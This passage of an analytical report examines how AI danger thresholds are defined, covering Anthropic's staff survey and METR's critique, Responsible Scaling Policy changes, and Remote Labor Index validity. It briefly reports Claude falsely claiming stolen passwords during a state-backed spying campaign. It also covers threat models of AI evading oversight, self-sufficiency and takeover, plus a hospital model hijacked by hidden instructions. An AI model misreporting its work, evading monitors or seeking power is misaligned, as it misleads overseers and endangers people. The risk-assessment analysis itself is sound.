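The staff's comments are more informative than the count. They thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and some said it could finish a week's work in under a day with some guidance. But it struggled to manage itself through a week of ambiguous work, to revise a plan when new information arrived, and to weigh the organisation's priorities against one another. A remote job requires all three, and they are close to what GDPval leaves out by giving the AI complete instructions and asking for one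 file. Asking colleagues was a crude way to find these weaknesses, but the automated tests had not revealed them.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, though it said the model was in a "gray zone". It still published a sabotage risk report written to the standard required for models that cross the threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that it had promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying solely on subjective judgments about the threshold. The other safeguard attached to AI R&D-4, security, was already in place, so the survey's result made little practical difference.

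### What METR found wrong with the survey

In its first Risk Report, published the same month, Anthropic also used the survey to support the broader claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR examined the argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May.

METR's most serious complaint about the survey was that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have picked that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. A 40% chance would hardly justify calling the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

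The wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. The survey's title mentioned the safety level at stake, and the table containing the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could only reduce the number of worrying answers. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Contacting all 16 would have been fairer and hardly more work.

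One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. According to METR, the accurate result was that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% after the follow-up and one had not answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

Better survey design would not have fixed METR's other main objection, that AI could speed up research enormously before it fully replaced any researcher. METR imagines AI doing all the programming, experiments and analysis while people choose what to investigate. Suppose a project takes a person one week to plan and nine weeks to carry out, and AI cuts the nine weeks to one. The project now takes two weeks instead of ten. Every researcher still has an essential job, so AI R&D-4 remains uncrossed, but each project finishes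 five times as fast. (Overall progress would probably speed up by less, because experiments compete for computing power.)

METR also wanted an argument for the assumption that AI research would serve as an early warning for other fields. It thought the assumption was probably correct, but Anthropic had not shown that AI would automate AI research before, for example, dangerous work in biology.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

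The months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. A company that relies on a threshold to decide whether a release is safe needs evidence beforehand. METR was also constrained, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although Anthropic allowed publication and made no redactions.

### Reliance, access and the pace of progress

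On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer uses the entry-level researcher as a threshold, and it has since revised that version several times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two split the dangers that AI R&D-4 had covered.

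The first of these describes AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to AI used throughout an AI company, where the AI could influence how its successors learn and distort the evidence about their safety, and later to AI in governments.

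The remote-only researcher threshold treats a model's standing within an institution as part of the danger. A model could cross it by being given new permissions, without becoming more capable. A model also doesn't need to be good enough to replace anyone to be dangerous.

The other threshold covers automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The acceleration condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace it had seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution to research substantially explains the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

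| | AI R&D-4 (2025) | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (2026) | Automated research (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | All the work of one junior remote researcher | Moderate autonomy and subterfuge | The work of the entire research staff, or enough to double the pace of progress |
| Access and reliance | Not part of the test | Extensive access and heavy reliance | Not part of the test, though doubling the pace would take heavy use |
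| Anthropic's own commitment | Security against non-state thieves; a case that risks are acceptable | Report on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and remaining risk | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests and outside review |

The acceleration route addresses METR's objection about partial automation, at least as written. Although Anthropic published the February Risk Report under the new policy, the report still relied on the old question of whether a model could replace a junior researcher. A model that can't replace one junior researcher can't replace the entire staff, but it might still double the pace of research.

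Measuring the pace is difficult too. Anthropic specifies that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to cross the threshold, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. Half of the staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 thought the model had at least doubled their own productivity. In July Anthropic also ruled out cases where AI greatly speeds up progress but only offsets a slowdown, so the overall pace stays constant. If easy discoveries ran out and the pace would have halved without AI, but AI doubled it again, the company would depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold.

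Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, whereas such a trend might simply continue. This makes sense for a threshold about runaway acceleration. But a company on such a trend would still depend heavily on its models, so the threshold about reliance and access has to cover that case.

### Meeting the threshold on expected progress

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than to what it had observed from current ones.

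METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

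A threshold of two falls well inside that interval, so the data cannot show whether the pace had already doubled. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index also measures well-specified tasks, so it is a poor guide to performance on the ambiguous, week-long work where Opus 4.6 had fallen short.

Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers speed up.

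METR also thought the company might have been late to recognise the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met before the data required it. Safeguards take time to build, and a company that waited for a clear doubling might start building them a year too late. But expectations are easier to adjust than measurements, and a company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could have predicted from the same figures that the trend would level off.

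### A better test with weaker consequences

The new policy's criteria are better than the old one's, because a model's access to training code is clearly relevant to whether it could sabotage training, and a rapid acceleration of AI progress is dangerous whether or not any particular job has disappeared. The thresholds also cover propensity, since Anthropic now has to report on what its models tend to do as well as what they can do. Persuasion still has no threshold of its own, although skill at deceiving colleagues would count as subterfuge.

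The old policy, however, was firmer about what Anthropic would do when a model reached a certain threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it as a "binary trigger" under which Anthropic would stop training the model unless it could be sure of safety. The company now separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

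Karnofsky, who argued that AIs without bodies could defeat humanity, supported this change. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical response, he thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy and prefers public goals. The critic objects that Anthropic had benefited from people believing its earlier promises.

The change affects Anthropic's commitments on protecting its models from theft. Under version 2.2, an expected doubling of progress could have obliged Anthropic to protect them against state-backed thieves, although that version measured progress differently. Version 3.4 recommends roughly that level of security to the industry, but commits Anthropic only to completing ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic may still reach that level, but failing to do so would no longer break a commitment.

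A footnote in version 2.2 qualified the earlier promise. It allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the government to act. The AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to "fully automate the work of a junior researcher", was also less precise than its wording suggests. In practice, the judgment depended on the opinions of 16 staff members, and then on those of five of them after a second conversation.

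Version 3.4 keeps some firm consequences. If a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy and let them publish their findings. It is unclear which model this covers if the company has crossed the threshold because of models it expects to build. Anthropic also promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It is unlikely to have that evidence with OpenAI and Google close behind.

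Anthropic could have combined the new thresholds with the old kind of commitment. Access is easier to observe than ability, because the company can look up which systems a model may change and how much model-written code a person reads before it runs. Anthropic could promise, for example, that no model will alter its successor's training without a check by someone outside the team. The threshold currently uses the words "highly", "extensive" and "moderate", and Anthropic decides what they mean.

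## Whether benchmark scores track dangerous capability

Anthropic can look up which of its systems a model may change. An outside assessor usually can't, and may have little to go on except published scores. The Remote Labor Index is designed to measure how much freelance work AI can do, and its automation rate is convenient because it is a single number that rises as models improve. Anyone who uses that rate to judge danger needs an argument that the ability to do freelance work is evidence of danger.

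### What the score is evidence of

Construct validity is how well a test measures what people use it to draw conclusions about. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which, unlike height, nobody can measure directly.

A test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider the GSM8K problem set generally valid as a test of school maths, but they want a clearer justification for treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

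For the same paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. These percentages are rough because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences.

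The Remote Labor Index does well by these standards. It uses real commissioned work, whereas fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Its evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. But agreement on whether a client would accept an animated advertisement, for example, only shows that the scoring is consistent, not whether the model could break into a hospital's network.

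Bean and colleagues distinguish several kinds of validity. The table applies six of them to the index as a measure of danger, a use Mazeika and colleagues never proposed.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | The index as a measure of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks relevant | Weak: few harmful plans involve redesigning a ring |
| Content | The tasks cover every important part | Poor: no information security or chemical engineering |
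| Ecological | The tasks resemble real settings | Good for freelance work, unknown for attacks |
| Predictive | Scores forecast later outcomes | Too few scores to tell |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same thing | Plausible, because abilities tend to rise together |
| Discriminant | Scores don't simply follow tests of other things | Poor: scores also rise with harmless skills |

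### How an average misleads

Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark separately measure each part of an ability that has several. This is especially important when assessing danger, because a harmful plan may need every part or only one.

Suppose a plan has five steps: choose a target, write a convincing message, break into a network, move the stolen money and recruit a courier. An AI succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first four but only 10% of the time at recruiting a courier. Its average success rate is 0.74. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan works is

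$$0.9^4 \times 0.1 \approx 0.066,$$

or 6.6%. An assessor who went by the average would overestimate the danger about elevenfold.

That 6.6% also depends heavily on the AI's circumstances. If the AI can approach ten possible couriers, it has a 65% chance of recruiting at least one, which raises the plan's chance of success to 43%. If a human accomplice can reliably provide the courier, the plan's chance of success rises to 66%. The AI is no more skilled in either case, so its average is still 0.74.

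Suppose another AI succeeds 10% of the time at four of the five steps and 90% of the time at the fifth, breaking into networks. Its average is only 26%. But someone who wants to shut down a hospital's computers may need only the break-in, and for that purpose this AI is very dangerous.

The automation rate is an average of the same kind, taken over projects in architecture, audio, data analysis and other fields. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate is no lower on projects that took humans longer. Models still cannot do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. This makes the rate harder to interpret than if models learned short jobs before long ones, and a score of 41% does not mean that a model can do the easiest 41% of remote work.

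Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, describes the same unevenness in Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the highest score. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls it "almost" AGI by a definition that already excludes physical work and dealing with people. Even within that definition, he finds that it falls well behind human ability in parts of many tasks.

The index also gives no credit for unfinished work. In the early results, about 36% of failed projects had incomplete deliverables, such as truncated videos. This rule makes sense for measuring automation, since a client who has to finish the job has not automated it. But a criminal may be willing to finish the job, so the automation rate can be close to zero while AI is already a great help to someone who corrects its mistakes.

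### Scores beside events

The best published automation rate has risen quickly. In October 2025 the leading agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%) to a professional standard. Claude Opus 4.6 later completed ten (4.17%). Claude Fable 5 reached 38 (15.8%) in July 2026, and by late October Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 51 (21.25%). In November Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

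The table sets these scores beside some of the events that worried people most.

| Event | Best published score at the time |
|---|---|
| May 2025: Anthropic activates stronger safeguards against biological misuse | None; the index did not exist |
| November 2025: Anthropic reports a spying campaign run largely by AI | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026: Anthropic holds back its first Mythos model as too dangerous | No higher than 4.17% |
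| July 2026: a Mythos model finds an attack on the HAWK signature scheme; OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 15.8% |

Anthropic introduced the biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4 and called them a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The model on the index closest to it in age, a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed two projects. Anthropic may have acted earlier than it needed to, since the laboratory trial with novices that summer found no clear benefit from AI on the core tasks.

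The spying campaign is harder to dismiss. Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later that month. Sonnet 4.5 completed only five projects on the index, and the model the attackers used would presumably have done no better.

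The attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, but it could still be useful because the attackers could check its claims. Work that needed this much supervision would probably have counted as a failure on the Remote Labor Index.

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) covered the public release of Fable 5 in June 2026. By then, Anthropic had already judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous to release. The best score on the index at that point was 4.17%, but the published rankings do not include Mythos Preview. Working with one researcher, Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures, and HAWK's designers withdrew it. The attack required exceptional mathematics,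 which a freelance video project does not test.

The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents working together. The best OpenAI model on the index that month scored 6.25%, although the agents may have been running on a stronger model. The index gives each project to one worker, with a critic to check the work, so it does not measure what a large group of agents can do.

These events differ in kind, and they are well-known cases rather than a random sample of harms. HAWK was not yet in use, and finding its weakness early was helpful. The break-in depended partly on the access that OpenAI's agents had. The biological safeguards show what a company feared, not what anyone did. Still, most of these events came when scores were low, which is a good reason not to find a low score reassuring.

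It is much harder to say whether danger rises with the score. The five record scores rose over 13 months, but so did much else in AI. The number of people using chatbots would correlate with these events just as well. A good test would need many models of similar age but different scores, and a measure of how dangerous each one was.

The early scores are also imprecise. With six successes in 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 5%, so chance could explain much of the difference between the 2025 models. Scale Labs does not publish confidence intervals for the automation rate, and Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by a single project in October. Scale Labs also publishes a finer measure, which ranks models by comparing their work directly. Models improved steadily on this measure even while they failed almost every project.

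Part of the July increase came with a change in the test. The Center for AI Safety raised the computing budget per project from $30 to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. It also added a critic, software for controlling a desktop computer, and up to 24 hours of working time. These changes are reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model can do with good tools, but they make it impossible to say how much of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% came from better models.

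An assessor who decided in October 2025 to raise the alarm once the best score reached 10% would have done so in July 2026, eight months after Anthropic reported the spying campaign and a month after the public release of the model that reached that score. A 2% threshold would have been met on the day the index was published, so neither threshold would have given much warning.

Human evaluation also takes time. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported that American export controls had interrupted the testing of Fable 5 after 218 projects, and that this was why its first published score was 16.1%. If that is right, the government restricted the model before the index finished measuring it.

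### An earlier argument about GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, raised a similar problem in a 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Some forecasters were using economic growth to define when and how suddenly AI would become transformative. Kokotajlo objected that what matters for safety is the point of no return, after which people can do little to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come before AI has any obvious effect on growth.

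AI's economic output depends on adoption. Companies have to buy AI, reorganise their work around it and persuade customers to accept the results, while somebody using AI to seize power needs none of this. Seizing power may also require different abilities. An AI that was excellent at persuasion or weapons research could change who holds power long before it could do most people's jobs.

One advantage of a remote-labour score over GDP is that it measures what AI can do before firms adopt it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark results. An assessor who relied on GDP would therefore notice new capabilities later than one who relied on the score.

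Kokotajlo's point about different abilities still applies, and it also applies in reverse. If a company trained a model to make excellent floor plans and product videos, the model's benchmark score would rise but the risk would hardly change.

### Why a broad score might still help

Defenders of broad scores can reply that dangerous skills usually develop alongside other skills. If models that are good at freelance work also tend to be good at hacking and biology, a score for one is indirect evidence about the others.

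The usual way to express this is a *latent factor model*, in which one hidden quantity influences many test results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents such models as the simplest mathematical way to check whether several benchmarks measure a shared ability. In its basic form,

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, adjusted to a scale shared by all benchmarks, and $g_i$ is the model's general ability. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly scores on benchmark $j$ depend on general ability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else that affects the score, including specialised skill and luck.

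The evidence for a large general factor is fairly good. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that a single component explained about three-quarters of the differences between language models across common benchmarks. Models with more general ability also did better on a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Those models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from building a weapon, but the result directly supports the idea that dangerous knowledge rises with general ability.

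Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reported a similar pattern in 2025. One general dimension accounted for much of the variation in benchmark scores. A smaller one set apart models that were good at working as agents but weaker at maths and vision, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models at the time.

Skills also seem to improve together over time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that most progress was continuous and broad, with little evidence that AI leaps ahead in a few narrow areas while the rest stand still. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, an assessor could expect them to improve along with ordinary work skills. But the tasks came from a database of lawful occupations, so the study can't show whether dangerous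 skills follow this pattern.

The defence is therefore right that dangerous capability tends to rise with benchmark scores. When the best automation rate nearly doubles within weeks, as it did between October and November 2026, it would be foolish to assume that hacking skill has stayed the same. Such a jump is a good reason to run more specific tests straight away.

### Why correlation doesn't show where danger starts

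Even a strong general factor leaves a lot unexplained. Suppose the Remote Labor Index has a loading of 0.9 on that factor and a hacking test has a loading of 0.8. If nothing else connects the two tests, their scores have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One score then accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (0.72<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.52).

These loadings are invented, but the real correlation may well be lower among the few leading models that a risk assessor mainly has to compare. Correlations tend to look strongest across a wide range, from very weak models to very strong ones. Leading models are close together in general ability, so specialised skill accounts for more of the difference between them. Developers can also weaken the correlation on purpose, for example by removing biology papers from a model's training data or by training it heavily on hacking.

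A more basic problem is that benchmark scores can rise with dangerous capability without anyone knowing which score corresponds to a dangerous level. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge ranked models by automation rate almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but overestimated GPT-5.5's rate almost threefold. If a judge that ranks models this well can be so wrong about the level of what it was designed to measure, a freelance-work score is unlikely to accurately indicate the level of dangerous capability, which it was not designed to measure.

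General scores have the same weakness when used to predict performance on ordinary work. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability and separately tests models on tasks its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The index alone does not show what score a model would need to meet that standard.

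Direct tests of danger don't always settle how dangerous a model is either. For its release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on a task involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

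The automation rate also about doubled between those two models, in line with the estimate of time saved. Scores for feasibility, arguably the more important measure, remained low. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company knew what result would have crossed it.

The level of capability that is dangerous can also change. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety measures on whether a new ability alters an existing risk, such as the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. If hospitals use an AI model to repair their software, attackers need more skill to get in, but they may need less if they get the same model first, even though its automation rate is identical in both cases.

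A remote-labour score would also be identical, or nearly so, for two products that Anthropic treats differently. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The safeguards should rarely interfere with a floor plan or an advertisement, so the score does not help decide who should get Mythos. The score also would not change if a hospital let the model order drugs without anyone checking, or if the person running the model could not be traced.

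## Other definitions and thresholds proposed for judging risk

Suppose a hospital group uses a model to order drugs and plan nurses' shifts. The model could complete perhaps one in ten projects on the Remote Labor Index, and it often loses track of long tasks. But it has logins for forty hospitals and can change other users' permissions, and for months managers have approved its decisions without reading them. One serious error, or an attacker who gave it hidden instructions, could leave several hospitals without insulin.

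The remote-worker definition gives no reason to worry about this model. People have proposed many other ways to define when AI becomes general or dangerous, but the hospital is a hard case for most of them because the danger there comes from access and reliance.

### Putting the body back

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed the coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's house. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a similar test in which an AI looks at the parts and instructions for flat-pack furniture and then controls a robot that assembles it. Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* objects that both tests have more to do with robotics than with intelligence.

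The robotics is the useful part of both tests for risk assessment. A robot that can navigate a strange kitchen could probably also open a storeroom or carry a package, and an AI controlling it would need less help from people who might call the police. But both tests would miss an AI that pays somebody $25 to run the errand, and they would miss an armed drone because it can't make coffee. One success is also weak evidence, so an assessor would learn more by testing the robot in a hundred kitchens and recording how often it succeeded and how long it took.

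Some forecasting questions require both physical and intellectual skills. One on Metaculus asks when a single system will pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on Metaculus's criteria have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even for questions that include robotics. Because the system has to meet every condition, the date depends on the skill it acquires last. That is reasonable for a question about generality, but an AI could do a lot of harm with its programming skills years before it could build the model car.

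### Testing mental faculties

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its tests are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and underlies most modern IQ tests. The tests cover ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, maths, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

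GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for storing long-term memories, because neither could keep learning from experience. These models are now old, but the separate scores show where a model is weak, which an automation rate does not. The zero for memory is relevant to any threat model that requires an AI to remember what it told somebody months earlier.

Developers can work around a model's weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and give the example of feeding a model a huge amount of text because it can't form memories. They say this shouldn't be mistaken for real memory, and they doubt it would work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Their distinction is sensible for comparing a machine's mind with a person's, but the maintainer of XZ Utils could not have told whether Jia Tan remembered their earlier conversations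 or looked them up. A risk assessor should therefore test the model both with and without its notes.

The method of averaging matters too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same models using different rules for combining the ten abilities, controlled by an exponent *p*. The usual formula for an average of this kind is

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

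where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ as a fraction of full marks. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. When *p* is 0.5, weak abilities count for more and it gets 49%. As *p* approaches zero, its score falls to zero because of the missing memory. A very large *p* has the opposite effect and brings the total close to the best single score, which for GPT-5 is 100%, since it got full marks in maths and in reading and writing.

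No single value of *p* is right for judging danger, because some harmful plans need every skill and others need only one. Keeping the ten scores separate makes more sense, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile.

The ten abilities also leave out much that matters for risk. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so a model could score 100% without knowing more virology than an educated adult. They test separate social skills, such as recognising an emotion in a face or working out what somebody else believes, but these tests don't show whether a model could keep a client for a year. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definitions, adds that the ten-ability definition excludes acting autonomously and leaves unclear whether a model may pass with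 the help of prompting.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't present their AGI score as a measure of danger. They list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI:

- *Pandemic AI* can design and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.
- *Cyberwarfare AI* can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Self-Sustaining AI* can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself.
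- *Recursive AI* can do all of AI research and development without people.
- *Replacement AI* does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones.

This list is more useful to a risk assessor than the AGI score. Pandemic AI, for example, has to produce the pathogen as well as design it, so an assessor has to ask who or what would do the laboratory work. But each definition is only a sentence long, and turning one into a test would take a threat model and a lot of expert work.

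### Skills that bring power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which systems might try to take power from people, and picks out those with three properties. They are *advanced*, meaning they outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They *plan*, using a model of the world to pursue objectives. And they are *strategically aware*, meaning they understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people and their surroundings.

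Carlsmith's definition suits risk assessment better than the remote-worker definition in two ways. An AI that excels at hacking but can't do other remote work, such as booking a flight, would satisfy the first condition. The other two conditions exclude chess programs and protein-folding models, which may outperform everyone at a valuable task but don't plan actions in the world.

Strategic awareness is hard to measure, since a model that understands its situation may also understand why it should hide this. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for something similar, "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it if it can learn enough about where it is running, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind promises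 to periodically review the model's capabilities and tendencies and the company's own defences.

Carlsmith's first condition concerns skills that could bring power, not the power a system already has. The hospital's model doesn't outperform anyone, so it would fall outside his definition even if it planned constantly and fully understood what it could do with its logins.

### AI that can survive without people

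Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier forecasting report supplied Karnofsky's figures for computing power, now works at METR and tries to avoid the term AGI. In January 2026 she proposed a different milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AIs that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would have to repair the power stations that run them, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build new data centres, presumably with large numbers of robots.

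People could have AI capable of all this and still not reach the milestone if they kept running the power stations themselves. Cotra considers that an advantage. She expects companies to automate chip-making and data centres as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who disagrees has a real disagreement with her about the future, whereas two people who disagree when using a phrase such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" may only mean different things by it.

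The self-sufficiency milestone matches one of RAND's conditions for extinction, that the AI can keep operating without people to maintain it. But it would come too late to be a safe warning. Cotra herself thinks AIs might take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical work, and she warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before adopting safeguards.

Cotra suggests a better measure in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. She proposes tracking how many people the current AI population needs to keep going. She guesses tens of millions, but would like to see the real figure worked out. The number matters because if AIs needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, they might be able to coerce that many or find enough willing defectors.

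Lee doubts that the number will fall that far for a long time, because people have to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors, and be in Chile to fix a mine that breaks down there. He also thinks much of the knowledge about making chips exists only in the heads of people who work in the factories. If they all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with their machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a very capable AI might work it out by experiment.

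She thinks a self-sufficient population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. If AI needs 10 million people today, that number would have to fall by about 60% every year to reach 1,000 in ten years. A regular count would show fairly soon whether anything like that was happening.

The count measures how much AI depends on people, so it doesn't capture the problem at the hospital, where people depend on AI. A model could put nurses and patients in great danger even if it would stop working within a day of a power failure.

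### Thresholds for particular hazards

The leading AI companies mostly decide which safeguards a model needs by listing the disasters they fear and setting a capability threshold for each, rather than by using a general definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has "High" thresholds, which require safeguards before release, and "Critical" ones, which require them during development as well. Google DeepMind sets "critical" levels for severe harm and lower "tracked" levels for some dangers.

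| Hazard | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make new ones, or makes one unaided | Helps poorly or moderately resourced attackers enough to add severe harm |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably secure targets. Critical: finds and exploits new flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe harm |
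| AI research | High: like giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can replace any team improving AI at Google for a similar cost |
| Manipulation | No threshold | "Exploratory" threshold |
| Escaping human control | Subjects for research, without thresholds | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |

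These thresholds don't depend on whether a model can do ordinary jobs, so they can apply to a specialist model that the remote-worker definition would miss. Developers can also use them to decide what to do next. In August 2026, when OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, it began monitoring all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also slowed the growth of its training runs, partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, which told people far more about the danger than Brockman did two days later when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

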